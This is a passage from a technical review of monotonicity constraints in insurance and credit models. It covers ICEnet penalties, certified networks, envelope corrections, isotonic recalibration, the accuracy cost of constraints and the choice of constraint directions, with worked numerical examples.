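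That paper introduces a network with a learned curve on every connection between units. Each curve is like a calibrator, except that its coefficients are running sums of exponentials, which keeps them in order without a projection. The network scored 69.6% to the smooth min-max network's 69.5% on reoffending and 65.49% to 65.47% on loan default, and the two tied on blog comments. The constraint helped most clearly on artificial data from a monotone formula with six inputs, where the median squared error was 0.05 with the constraint and 16,063 for the same kind of network without it.

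The networks differed much more in size than in accuracy. Nolte and colleagues predicted reoffending with 69.3% accuracy using 37 parameters, while a network trained without monotonicity constraints and then checked for monotonicity had 23,112 parameters and reached 68.8%. An actuary could print 37 numbers on one page, although following the calculation through them would be harder.

None of these comparisons uses insurance claims. Runje and Shankaranarayana name insurance risk as an application, but the closest benchmark is loan default. The ranking could change on claims data, where claims are rare, many policies last only part of a year, and the target is a count or an amount instead of a yes or no. The small differences in the table therefore give an insurer little basis for choosing one construction over another.

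For an insurer that already uses a constrained GBM, the useful comparison is between that model and a monotone network. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, makes this point about credit scoring, where researchers still tend to compare monotone networks with unconstrained ones even though constrained boosting already guarantees monotonicity. In Tan's tests on artificial data, the tree models' scores went flat for inputs beyond the training range, while a strictly increasing network continued to rank them. In the table above, XGBoost trails the sigmoid network on all three tasks where it has results, but these results are weak evidence about claim frequency, where boosted trees have done well.

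Networks that are monotone by construction do not always fit best. In one experiment in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), a freely trained network with an added training device had a lower error than Sartor and colleagues' design and showed no monotonicity violations on a fine grid of test points in any of ten runs.

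## Penalties, verification and correction after training

A network that is monotone by construction satisfies the constraint whatever weights it learns. An insurer can instead leave the network unrestricted and penalise violations during training, search the trained network for any that remain, or correct its predictions afterwards. A penalty alone is a soft constraint, which makes violations rarer but does not rule them out.

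### ICEnet

Richman and Wüthrich named their ICEnet after individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which analysts normally draw after training. ICEnet calculates these curves during training and adds a penalty wherever one slopes in the wrong direction.

For each policy, the algorithm makes copies that differ from it in a single factor. The copies for bonus-malus, for instance, cover every level in the data, while the driver, car and location stay the same. One network predicts a claim frequency for the policy and for all its copies. Training then minimises a loss with three parts:

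$$L(n) = L^D(y_n, \hat y_n) + L_2(n) + L_3(n).$$

The first part is the Poisson deviance for policy $n$. $L_2$ penalises rough curves, using a formula that actuaries have long applied to mortality tables. It is zero for a straight line or a parabola and grows as a curve becomes more jagged. $L_3$ is the monotonicity penalty:

$$L_3(n) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{M}} \lambda_j \sum_{u=2}^{K_j} \max\left[\delta_j \left(f(\tilde{\boldsymbol{x}}_n^{[j]}(u)) - f(\tilde{\boldsymbol{x}}_n^{[j]}(u-1))\right),\ 0\right].$$

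$\mathcal{M}$ is the set of constrained factors, $K_j$ is the number of values of factor $j$, and $\tilde{\boldsymbol{x}}_n^{[j]}(u)$ is the copy of policy $n$ with factor $j$ set to its $u$-th value. The modeller sets $\delta_j$ to −1 if the prediction should rise with the factor and to 1 if it should fall. The weight $\lambda_j$ determines how heavily a violation is penalised.

Suppose the network predicts frequencies of 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.14 for one policy at four successive bonus-malus levels. The penalty applies only to the fall from 0.12 to 0.11, which adds $0.01\lambda$ to the loss. Training removes such a fall only if the penalty outweighs the resulting worse fit to the claims, so a fall that matches the claims well will remain when $\lambda$ is small.

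### The French motor experiment

Richman and Wüthrich applied the monotonicity penalty to bonus-malus, population density and vehicle power, and the smoothing penalty to those three factors as well as driver age and vehicle age. They made 383 artificial copies of each policy, which added almost 234 million copies to the 610,206 training policies. A training run took about 12 minutes on a graphics card, while the same network without constraints took 3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

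Richman and Wüthrich chose the penalty weights by hand, trying different values until the curves looked smooth and monotone enough, without considering accuracy. Because training starts from random weights, they trained each kind of network ten times. They also averaged the ten networks' predictions, which usually gives a better and more stable result. The table shows their results as Poisson deviance, for which lower is better.

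| Constraints | Training loss, average of 10 runs | Test loss, average of 10 runs | Standard deviation of test loss | Test loss of averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2381 | 0.2387 | 0.00035 | 0.2383 |
| Monotonicity | 0.2384 | 0.2385 | 0.00014 | 0.2382 |
| Smoothing | 0.2385 | 0.2388 | 0.00039 | 0.2385 |
| Both | 0.2386 | 0.2388 | 0.00024 | 0.2385 |

Monotonicity alone slightly improved the test loss, and adding smoothing removed the improvement. The gain from monotonicity was less than 0.1% of the loss and no larger than the usual variation between runs, so the safest conclusion is that this constraint did not worsen the test loss. The gap between training and test loss shrank from 0.0006 to 0.0001, which suggests that the constrained network fitted less of the noise.

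Richman and Wüthrich's results imply that some individual curves still fell somewhere under the constraints, but they do not report how many. For each test policy, they compared the monotonicity penalty with and without the constraints. Most penalties decreased or hardly changed, but a few policies had a higher penalty with the constraints for bonus-malus and density. Since the penalty is never negative, these higher penalties must be positive, so the curves still fall at some point. Richman and Wüthrich observed these increases where the original curve was already monotone and ICEnet altered it. An insurer could count such curves exactly for its own model. For the three constrained factors and the 67,801 test policies, this would take about 15 million predictions, a small fraction of the computation used in training.

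*How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (Gupta, Shukla and colleagues, 2019) did count how many individual curves were monotone. Its method penalised negative slopes only at the training examples. On US census data, 85.6% of the curves were monotone. On data about airline extras, such as seat upgrades, where purchases should fall as the price rises, 98.5% were. If 1.5% of curves failed in the French test set, about 1,000 policies would have a curve that goes the wrong way. The penalty itself may be part of the problem on the census data, because it adds up the slopes of all the constrained factors before checking the sign, so a steep rise in one factor can cancel out a fall in another. ICEnet penalises each factor separately.

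To save time, Richman and Wüthrich tried a local version of ICEnet that copies each policy only at the five values around its own. It had an average test loss of 0.2386 and needed no graphics card, but the monotonicity scores for bonus-malus and density did not improve. They also tried a single weight for all the penalties, varying it from 0.00001 to 100,000. The strongest penalties gave a poor fit and nearly flat curves for bonus-malus, density and vehicle age; a flat curve incurs no penalty of either kind.

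A penalty becomes less reliable as the number of factors grows, because training can check only a limited number of points. Nine factors with ten values each give a billion combinations. In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, networks penalised for violating convexity, a related constraint, broke it more often as the number of inputs grew, because the same effort covered the input range more thinly.

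### Proving that no violation exists

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) shows that plots of individual curves can mislead. The paper describes a network trained with a monotonicity penalty to predict whether defendants would reoffend. For one defendant, the curves for all four constrained factors rose as they should. But when several of those factors fell together, the predicted risk went up, so there was a violation between the two cases, on a curve that nobody had plotted. The copies in ICEnet differ from real policies in one factor at a time, so they can also miss violations of this kind.

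Liu and colleagues use a solver, a program that finds the minimum of a function subject to inequalities, to search the whole input range. Consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units:

$$f(\boldsymbol{x}) = \sum_i a_i \max(0,\ \boldsymbol{w}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{x} + b_i).$$

Its slope with respect to factor $\ell$ is the sum of $a_i w_{i\ell}$ over the units that are active, meaning those with a positive input. The slope therefore depends only on which units are active, and there are finitely many combinations. The solver looks for

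$$U = \min_{\boldsymbol{x},\ \ell \in \alpha}\ \sum_i a_i\, w_{i\ell}\, z_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is the set of constrained factors and $z_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is active at $\boldsymbol{x}$ and 0 if not. If $U$ is zero or more, the network is monotone everywhere in the range. If not, the solver returns a point where the prediction goes the wrong way.

For example, let $u$ be the bonus-malus level and $v$ the vehicle age, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let the score be

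$$0.3\max(0, u) - 0.4\max(0,\ u + v - 1).$$

The slope in $u$ is 0.3 while $u + v$ is below 1, and −0.1 above that. For a new vehicle ($v = 0$), $u + v$ never exceeds 1, so the score rises with $u$ throughout. For an old vehicle with $v = 0.8$, the score rises to 0.06 at $u = 0.2$ and then falls to −0.02 at $u = 1$. The solver would find this violation even if the insurer had no customers with old vehicles and bad records. If we change the weight of −0.4 to −0.2, the slopes become 0.3 and 0.1 and the network passes, although one of its weights is still negative.

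A ReLU network with only non-negative weights could not contain this term. Liu and colleagues found that certified networks do use negative weights. In one of them, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a constrained input to the output had a negative product of weights.

The training procedure alternates between the penalty and the solver:

1. Train the network with a penalty on negative slopes at 1,024 random points, drawn anew at each step from the whole input range.
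2. Calculate the smallest slope $U$, or a lower limit for it.
3. Stop if the result is at least zero. Otherwise, multiply the penalty weight by ten and train again.

The penalty in step 1 squares the slopes, so it becomes very weak as a slope approaches zero. This is probably why Liu and colleagues found that $U$ always ended up slightly below zero, and they added a small positive constant to the penalty. Very high weights can also make training fail, and when this happened they reduced the size of the training steps.

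The proof covers every combination of inputs within the ranges the modeller gives the solver, but none outside them. If the range for vehicle age ends at 30 years, the price of insuring a 31-year-old car might still fall as the bonus-malus level rises.

### What the proof costs

How long the check takes depends largely on the number of on-or-off variables. With 100 units in the first layer, it took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer. Exact solutions become impractical at around 1,000 variables, although a solver can sometimes stop early with a lower limit that is good enough.

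Depth is a bigger problem because the slope of a deep network is a sum over all paths from the input to the output, and the direct method needs a variable for each combination of one unit from each hidden layer. Three hidden layers of 20 units have 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations, and Liu and colleagues write that current solvers cannot finish such a check in an hour. The network in the French experiment, with layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, has 4,096.

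Liu and colleagues therefore check a deep network in pairs of layers. If every pair is monotone, so is the whole network, and the computation grows with the number of pairs instead of the number of paths. But a network can be monotone even when one of its pairs is not, so a failed check does not prove a violation, and the procedure may penalise a network that was already monotone. To let the other factors move the prediction freely, half of the units in every second layer are unconstrained and receive no input from the constrained factors.

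Verifying that an additive model is monotone requires no solver, because its prediction is a sum of separate curves. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, note that the model is monotone in a factor exactly when that factor's curve is. They check the slope of each curve at evenly spaced points, which is reliable as long as the curve is smooth and the points are close together.

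### Training on counterexamples

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, also use a solver, but turn each violation it finds into a new training example. Before any correction, about 55% of the test cars in a fuel economy dataset had a violation in at least one direction, with weight, engine size and power all constrained. In a heart disease dataset with two constrained factors, the share was 99%.

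For each training record, the solver looks for two counterexamples. One is a copy with lower values of the constrained factors and the highest prediction above the record's own. The other is a copy with higher values and the lowest prediction below the record's own. For numeric targets, the algorithm sets the target of all three to the average of their predictions and retrains the model. With claim counts, this would replace the policy's actual count with a prediction, so an insurer should test the method carefully before using it.

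On average, the procedure reduced violations on test records by 62%, but the results varied widely. In the census data, test violations fell from 84 to 0 for hours worked and from 1,903 to 700 for capital gains. Having no violations on the test set does not rule out violations for other people. Test error usually fell as well, for instance from 9.33 to 8.63 on fuel economy with three constrained factors. But when Sivaraman and colleagues picked the network with the fewest violations instead of the one with the best fit, its corrected predictions had a higher error than those of the original network.

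### Correcting each prediction

The same paper offers a separate method that does give a guarantee. It leaves the network as it is and replaces each prediction with the highest value that the network gives to any copy with equal or lower values of the constrained factors:

$$f^{u}(\boldsymbol{x}_\alpha, \boldsymbol{x}_{\neg\alpha}) = \max_{\boldsymbol{x}'_\alpha \le \boldsymbol{x}_\alpha} f(\boldsymbol{x}'_\alpha, \boldsymbol{x}_{\neg\alpha}).$$

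Sivaraman and colleagues call this the upper envelope and prove that it is monotone for any function $f$. When a driver's bonus-malus level rises, the earlier copies remain available and new ones are added, so the maximum cannot fall. The lower envelope instead takes the lowest value among copies with equal or higher factors. For the dip in the Belgian bonus-malus multipliers, the upper envelope raises the 1.38 to 1.45, and the lower envelope cuts the 1.45 to 1.38.

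With several constrained factors, the search for the maximum has to cover them jointly, because taking the maximum along each factor separately can leave violations. The upper envelope never lowers a price, so the total premium will be too high unless the insurer scales all prices down by the same percentage, which preserves their order.

This problem is easier for the solver because one end of the comparison is fixed. Finding the correction for a given input added a few seconds, whereas finding the worst violating pair anywhere took 48 minutes. These times are for a tiny network, with three layers of 12 units, and they grow with network size. At three seconds a quote, the 67,801 French test policies would take about 56 hours. An insurer can avoid the solver if the factor has a fixed list of levels. The French data have 111 bonus-malus levels and 12 levels of vehicle power, so finding the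 exact maximum over both takes at most 1,332 predictions per quote.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression finds the sequence of values closest to the data that never decreases. Given observations $y_1, \dots, y_n$ in a known order, with weights $w_i$ such as exposure, it solves

$$\min_{\mu_1 \le \dots \le \mu_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(y_i - \mu_i)^2.$$

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm gives the exact answer. It goes through the values in order, and whenever one is lower than the one before, it replaces both with their weighted average. If that average is lower than the value before it, the algorithm merges again. The table shows five invented groups of drivers.

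| Bonus-malus group | 1 (best) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-years | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Claims | 70 | 90 | 40 | 105 | 60 |
| Claims per 100 policy-years | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| After pooling | 7.0 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 12.0 |

Group 3 has a lower frequency than group 2, so the algorithm merges them into one group with 130 claims in 1,500 policy-years, or 8.7 per 100. Group 4's frequency is lower still, so it joins the merged group, which then has 235 claims in 3,000 policy-years, or 7.8 per 100. This is above group 1's frequency and below group 5's, so the algorithm stops. Unlike the envelopes, pooling leaves the expected number of claims unchanged, at 365. Wüthrich and Ziegel (2023) note in *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* that the solution is also the best monotone fit under the Poisson deviance and many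 other measures of error.

For a GLM, an actuary can pool a factor's multipliers in the same way. In a GBM or neural network, every policy has its own curve, so the insurer would have to pool each curve separately when it calculates the price.

Isotonic regression does not work well as a complete pricing model. Two policies have a known order only if they agree on every unconstrained factor, and with many factors this rarely happens. In Liu and colleagues' tests, isotonic regression predicted 62.1% of loan outcomes correctly, compared with 65.2% for the certified network.

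### Isotonic recalibration orders prices by score

Wüthrich and Ziegel use isotonic regression to make prices auto-calibrated, which means that customers who pay the same price have claims that match that price on average. No price group then subsidises another. A neural network usually lacks this property and may even get the overall average wrong.

Wüthrich and Ziegel's method ranks policies by the network's prediction and then runs the pooling algorithm on the actual claims in that order. Each pooled block becomes a price level, equal to the average claim cost in the block. On 683 Swedish motorcycle claims, the network's average prediction was 24,526 kronor, while the actual average was 24,641. Recalibration made the two averages equal and replaced 656 different predictions with 23 price levels. The highest level was based on a single observation, so Wüthrich and Ziegel merged it with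 the next one, which left 22.

Wüthrich and Ziegel prove that the expected number of levels falls as the noise in the data grows, provided the ranking is correct. In a simulation with 100 observations, there were 46 levels with little noise and 13 with ten times as much. They argue that fewer levels make the prices easier to explain, since a person can describe 22 groups of customers. But a customer's group still depends on all 626 parameters of the network.

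Recalibration does not make prices monotone in a rating factor. The final price is $g(\pi(\boldsymbol{x}))$, where $\pi$ is the network's prediction and $g$ never decreases. Suppose the network predicts a frequency of 0.12 for a driver at bonus-malus level 3 and 0.11 for the same driver at level 4. If $g$ maps both predictions to the same value, the prices are equal. Otherwise, the driver pays less at level 4, which violates monotonicity. Because $g$ cannot reverse the order of two predictions, it also cannot create a violation, so a monotone model stays monotone after recalibration.

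### The guarantees compared

The table covers these methods and those that build the constraint into trees, lattices or networks. A reviewer can also test a model built with any of them by changing one factor for a sample of policies and comparing the predictions.

| Method | Hard or soft | Where the guarantee holds | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained boosted trees | Hard, except with linear formulas in the leaves | Every combination of known values; missing values have no natural place in the order | The list of directions in the training settings |
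| Calibrators and lattices | Hard, once the final adjustment has run | Every combination of inputs | Whether neighbouring heights and grid values are in order |
| Networks with sign constraints, including min-max networks | Hard | Every combination of inputs | The signs of the weights and the activation functions |
| Bounded slope plus a straight line | Hard | Every combination of inputs | The limits on the weights and the slope of the line |
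| Integral of a positive network | Hard for the exact integral | One factor; numerical integration may leave small dips | Calculated scores at closely spaced values |
| ICEnet and other penalties | Soft | Nowhere | The share of individual curves that go the wrong way |
| Certified networks | Hard, once the check succeeds | The input ranges given to the solver | The solver's result, which anyone with the weights can reproduce |
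| Training on counterexamples | Soft | Nowhere | The number of violations left on test records |
| Upper or lower envelope | Hard | The input ranges searched, if every quote goes through the correction | The prices before and after correction |
| Isotonic regression on one factor's multipliers | Hard | The levels of that factor | The corrected multipliers |
| Isotonic recalibration | Neither | No rating factor, unless the original model was already monotone in it | The price levels and the average claims at each |

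## What the constraints cost in accuracy, and what happens when they are wrong

A constrained model has fewer ways to fit the data than an unconstrained one, so it may predict less accurately. The most thorough measurement of this loss of accuracy comes from credit, where lenders predict whether a borrower will default. Koklev's December 2025 benchmark, mentioned earlier, compared constrained and unconstrained versions of XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost on five public datasets, none of which contains insurance claims.

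### The price of monotonicity in credit models

Koklev trained the constrained and unconstrained versions on the same records with the same factors, and tested them on the same held-out records. Koklev also tuned each version separately over the same grid of settings, which had 625 combinations for most datasets. With XGBoost, the best constrained model had deeper trees than the best unconstrained one on four of the five datasets. An insurer that adds constraints to an existing model without retuning it may therefore overestimate the loss in accuracy.

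The two of Koklev's measures that matter most here are the area under the curve (AUC) and the Brier score. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise), and lower is better. The Brier score is the closer parallel for pricing, because doubling every prediction would double every premium but leave the AUC unchanged.

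The "price of monotonicity" is the relative loss from adding the constraints:

$$\text{PoM}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{uncon}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{mono}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{uncon}}} \times 100\%, \qquad \text{PoM}_{\text{Brier}} = \frac{\text{Brier}_{\text{mono}} - \text{Brier}_{\text{uncon}}}{\text{Brier}_{\text{uncon}}} \times 100\%.$$

A positive value means the constraints reduced performance, and a negative value means they improved it. The AUC version makes losses look small because even random guessing scores 0.5. If an AUC of 0.78 falls by 1.1%, the model loses about 3% of its advantage over guessing.

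Koklev used a paired bootstrap to estimate how much chance affects the results. The procedure randomly resamples the test set with replacement, then compares both models on that sample to calculate the loss in accuracy from the constraints. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of these estimates form a confidence interval. The interval does not cover the variation that would come from training on different records, since Koklev used a single split per dataset.

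The table's two middle columns of losses are averages over the three libraries. The last column comes from XGBoost models that Koklev deliberately constrained in the wrong directions.

| Dataset | Defaults in training data (approx.) | Constrained factors | AUC loss | Brier loss | AUC loss, directions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (personal loans) | 166,000 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
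| Give Me Some Credit | 7,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 4,600 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 350 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% | about 4% |
| German consumer credit | 210 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |

The constraints barely reduced accuracy on the two largest datasets. On German credit, the differences could all be due to chance, since the test set has only 300 borrowers. The exception is the Polish data, where the constraints also reduced the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well the model picks out rare bankruptcies, by about 15%.

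Koklev attributes the Polish result to the large number of constraints relative to the amount of data. Overlap among the factors may also contribute. For example, the ratio of net profit to assets is the product of two other ratios, net profit to sales and sales to assets, and all three are constrained. Among companies with the same ratio of profit to assets, those with higher sales relative to assets have thinner margins, and it is not obvious that they are safer. Yet the constraint allows a tree to split on sales to assets only if the split assigns lower risk to the higher ratio. A motor insurer would create the same difficulty by constraining a car's power, its weight and its power-to-weight ratio.

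The test with reversed directions supports this doubt. If the true effect rises and the constraint permits only a fall, the model can usually do no better than a flat curve, which largely removes the factor. The loss therefore roughly measures how much the model needs the constrained factors. In Give Me Some Credit, where these include late payments, the loss is 21.2%, about a hundred times the loss with the right directions. For the Polish data, reversing the directions made the loss only 1.6 times as large. Koklev concludes that constraining this dataset reduces accuracy substantially either way, but also suggests reconsidering the directions when the original constraints lose nearly as much accuracy as the reversed ones. Because the test reverses all the directions at once, it cannot identify a single wrong one among many that are right.

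An average loss in accuracy also does not show who is affected. In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025) applied constraints to XGBoost on Lending Club data and found that the constraints moved predictions towards the mean. Predicted risk fell more for borrowers who defaulted than for those who repaid, which would explain why the constrained model did worse. The same pattern in insurance would mean charging the riskiest customers too little.

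### The evidence from insurance

Few comparable insurance studies exist, and the two that apply constraints both use the French motor data. König and Loser (2024) compared twelve models in *Claim Frequency Modeling in Insurance Pricing*, a case study for the German Actuarial Association. They trained boosted trees both without restrictions and with predicted frequency forced to rise with the bonus-malus level. XGBoost and LightGBM remained the best predictors under the constraint, ahead of GLMs, additive models and neural networks. In their summary, König and Loser rank the models but do not report how much accuracy the constrained models lost. In the other study, Richman and Wüthrich added a monotonicity penalty to a neural network, which left its test loss practically unchanged. Henckaerts and colleagues recommended constraints for the Belgian data but did not apply any.

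Koklev's table gives some idea of how much accuracy constraints might lose on other data. One would predict a small loss on the French data, because the training set contains 23,737 claims, more than the number of defaults in four of the five credit datasets, and Richman and Wüthrich constrained three of nine factors. A large loss would be less surprising in a severity model for a small portfolio, which might have a few hundred claims and many constrained factors.

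### When a constraint helps and when it harms

Suppose an insurer has three equally large groups of drivers, with low, medium and high annual mileage. Their true claim frequencies are 0.10, 0.08 and 0.12. The low-mileage group may claim more often than the medium group because people who rarely drive are out of practice. The actuary assumes that more driving means more claims and constrains the predicted frequency to increase with mileage.

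| Annual mileage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim frequency | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Best increasing fit | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Error in the price | −10% | +12.5% | 0% |

The fit merges the low and medium groups, as isotonic regression would. *Isotonic Optimization in Tariff Construction* (1975) applied this technique to insurance rates. Total premiums still match total claims, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. But a competitor without the constraint could offer medium-mileage drivers a lower price, leaving the insurer with more low-mileage drivers, who pay 10% too little. More data would not help, because the error comes from the constraint and not from chance.

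But with little data, even this wrong constraint can improve the prices. If each group has $n$ policy-years, the observed frequency of a group with true frequency $\lambda$ has a variance of $\lambda/n$. Averaged over the low and medium groups, the squared error is $0.09/n$ when the insurer estimates them separately and $0.01^2 + 0.045/n$ when it merges them. The $0.01^2$ comes from ignoring the real difference between the groups, while the error due to chance, $0.045/n$, is half as large as with separate estimates. The table gives the square roots of the two squared errors, in claims per 100 policy-years.

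| Policy-years per group | Typical error, separate groups | Typical error, merged groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 450 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4,500 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Below 450 policy-years, merging the groups gives better estimates even though the true curve dips. A real constraint merges them only when the observed frequency falls, so the threshold is somewhat lower than 450.

If the true frequencies do increase, the best increasing fit to simple group averages like these is never further from the truth, in total squared error, than the raw frequencies. The benefit is largest when data are scarce. Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2012), in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, built known directions into Bayesian networks, which model how the probabilities of several variables depend on one another. Accuracy improved most with very small training sets,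 including some of fewer than ten examples. With abundant data, a correct constraint changes little because the unconstrained model already learns the right direction, which is probably why the constraint reduced accuracy so little on Lending Club.

### Choosing the direction

Koklev chose the direction of each constraint based on economic reasoning, earlier research, evidence from the training data only, and a check that the numerical codes run in a meaningful order. Factors with an unclear effect, such as age, were left unconstrained. Some commercial software also leaves the choice to the user. DataRobot's *Constraints (monotonic)* page gives the example that a higher home value should raise expected claim losses.

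Other tools infer the direction from the data. Driverless AI, an automated modelling product from H2O, constrains a factor when its raw correlation with the target is above 0.1 or below −0.1, according to its *Monotonicity Constraints* page. The threshold is adjustable, but the default is poorly suited to insurance. If half of an insurer's customers have a claim frequency of 0.05 and the other half 0.10, the correlation between belonging to the riskier half and the number of claims is only about 0.09, because most customers in both halves have no claims. At the default threshold, Driverless AI would not constrain this factor, even though it doubles the risk.

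Without a threshold, chance can decide a constraint's direction. In a tutorial on the Taiwanese credit card data, Hall (2017) constrained all 23 factors according to the sign of their correlation with default. One of the monthly bill amounts had a correlation of −0.005. With 30,000 customers, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.006 in either direction, so the direction of that constraint might as well have been chosen at random.

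A strong raw correlation can also have the wrong sign, because it does not hold other inputs fixed. The invented figures below show claims and policy-years for cars with low and high engine power.

| | Low power | Frequency | High power | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young drivers | 100 claims in 500 | 0.20 | 24 claims in 100 | 0.24 |
| Older drivers | 25 claims in 500 | 0.05 | 54 claims in 900 | 0.06 |
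| All drivers | 125 claims in 1,000 | 0.125 | 78 claims in 1,000 | 0.078 |

Powerful cars have 20% more claims in each age group but 38% fewer overall, because mostly older drivers own them. An actuary who relied on the overall figure would constrain the price to fall as power rises. In a model that also includes age, the best fit under this constraint gives power no effect, and young owners of powerful cars pay about 14% too little. The right direction for a constraint therefore depends on which other factors are in the model, and an actuary should reconsider it whenever those factors change.

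Koklev and Hall chose opposite directions for the credit limit in the Taiwanese data. Hall's correlation between the limit and default is −0.15, so customers with higher limits default less often. Koklev constrained predicted risk to rise with the limit, reasoning that a larger exposure means more risk. Lenders probably give higher limits to customers they trust, and with payment history held fixed, risk could rise or fall with the limit. If Koklev's choice is wrong, it may account for part of the 1.1% loss on this dataset. Retraining the model with only that constraint removed would show how much.

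Choosing directions after seeing the data carries a further risk. In the earlier example of two groups with 1,000 policy-years each, an actuary who chose the direction from the claims would get it wrong about one time in four. The constraint would make the mistake harder to notice, because the curves would be smooth and consistent, and people can usually think of a reason for either direction afterwards. The NAIC's check of plots against the expected direction would also become circular. Hall calculated the correlations on all the records before setting some aside for testing, so the test records had already influenced the model. This hardly matters with so many customers, but in a small portfolio it would make the constrained model look better than it is.

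A safer procedure is to write down the expected direction and the reason for it before fitting any model, then check the direction against the training data. If the claims data clearly contradict it, the actuary should find out why before imposing the constraint.

### Testing whether a relationship is monotone

Statisticians have developed tests for such contradictions. Most assume that the true curve is monotone and calculate how often chance alone would produce reversals as large as those in the data. The simplest compare the averages of neighbouring groups of observations, or the slopes of lines fitted to short intervals, as in *Testing convex hypotheses on the mean of a Gaussian vector*.

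*Testing monotonicity via local least concave majorants* (2014) uses running totals instead. For the three mileage groups, the running totals of the frequencies are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.30. If the frequencies never fell, each increase in the total would be at least as large as the one before. The highest set of totals that has this property and never exceeds the actual ones is 0.09, 0.18 and 0.30, and its increases are the constrained frequencies, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.12. The largest gap between the two sets, here 0.01, measures the violation. Simulations show how large a gap chance would produce.

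*Nonparametric Bayesian testing for monotonicity* (Scott, Shively and Walker, 2013) describes a test in which the analyst states in advance how probable it is that the curve is monotone. The test then updates this probability by comparing how well monotone and non-monotone curves explain the data. This suits insurance, where the actuary often has a strong expectation about the curve's direction before seeing any claims.

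Tests often miss a small dip in thin data. In the mileage example, with 1,000 policy-years per group, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the fall from 0.10 to 0.08 only about 44% of the time. Detecting it 90% of the time would take about 3,900 policy-years per group. *Testing Un-Separated Hypotheses by Estimating a Distance* (2013) also predicts that a small local bump will be hard to detect in small datasets, although its test classifies nearly all curves correctly as the data grow. The constraint may still be wrong when a test finds no violation, so the actuary needs a reason for its direction that does not come from the same claims.

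Most of these tests also examine one factor at a time, so they can be misled by the same mixture of drivers that reversed the effect of engine power. *Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models* (2012) extends them to several factors at once. An insurer could also adapt the method in *Central limit theorems for the $L_p$-error of smooth isotonic estimators* (2018), which measures the distance between a monotone curve and an unconstrained one fitted to the same data. For a pricing model, the actuary would

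1. fit the model with and without the constraint on one factor, and record how much worse the constrained version fits the claims,
2. simulate new claims for every policy from the constrained model, so that the constraint is true in the simulated data,
3. fit both versions to the simulated claims and record the difference again, and
4. repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

If the difference in the real claims is larger than in 95% of the simulations, the constraint is probably removing a real effect. This approximate test accounts for the other factors and for policies that last only part of a year. It requires hundreds of model fits, so an insurer might reserve it for the few factors whose direction is in doubt.

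## How the guarantee can be lost between the model and the premium

A hard constraint guarantees the direction of one model's predictions. The insurer then turns those predictions into a premium using a second model, perhaps a vendor's score, a rate table, manual adjustments and limits on renewal increases. Any of these can reverse the order that the constraint enforces.

A later step preserves the order of the model's predictions if the insurer applies the same rule to every policy and the rule never turns a higher input into a lower result. Adding a fixed expense, dividing by a fixed percentage and setting a minimum premium all meet these conditions. The order can be lost when a higher input sometimes gives a lower result, or when the rule uses another input that changes along with the constrained factor.

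### Frequency up, severity down

Suppose an insurer constrains predicted frequency to rise with a rating factor but leaves the severity model unconstrained. From a low to a high value of the factor, frequency rises from 0.05 to 0.06 claims a year, as the constraint requires, but the average claim falls from 2,000 to 1,600 euros. The pure premium therefore falls from 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 euros to 0.06 × 1,600 = 96 euros. If expenses are 40 euros per policy plus 25% of the premium, the customer pays 187 euros at the low value and 181 euros at the high one.

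The pure premium rises only if the product of the frequency and severity multipliers is greater than 1. Multipliers of 1.20 and 0.80 give 0.96, so the pure premium falls by 4%. In a GBM or neural network, both multipliers can vary from policy to policy, so the pure premium may rise for some customers and fall for others. The problem cannot arise for a factor that the severity model leaves out, such as bonus-malus in the Belgian GLM.

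Opposite effects on frequency and severity are common, according to Goldburd and colleagues. In the Belgian GLM of Henckaerts and colleagues, drivers who add comprehensive cover have about 10% fewer liability claims than those with liability cover alone, but their claims cost about 20% more, so their pure premium is 8% higher. *An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data* (2023) describes a claims simulator whose default settings come from Belgian results. In those settings, drivers aged 61 to 65 have a frequency 8% below that of drivers in their fifties but a severity 35% above it, so their pure premium is 24% higher, even though frequency never rises with age up to that point. Population density could work similarly. An underwriting prompt in *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* links dense areas to minor collisions, and sparse areas to fewer crashes at potentially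 higher speeds.

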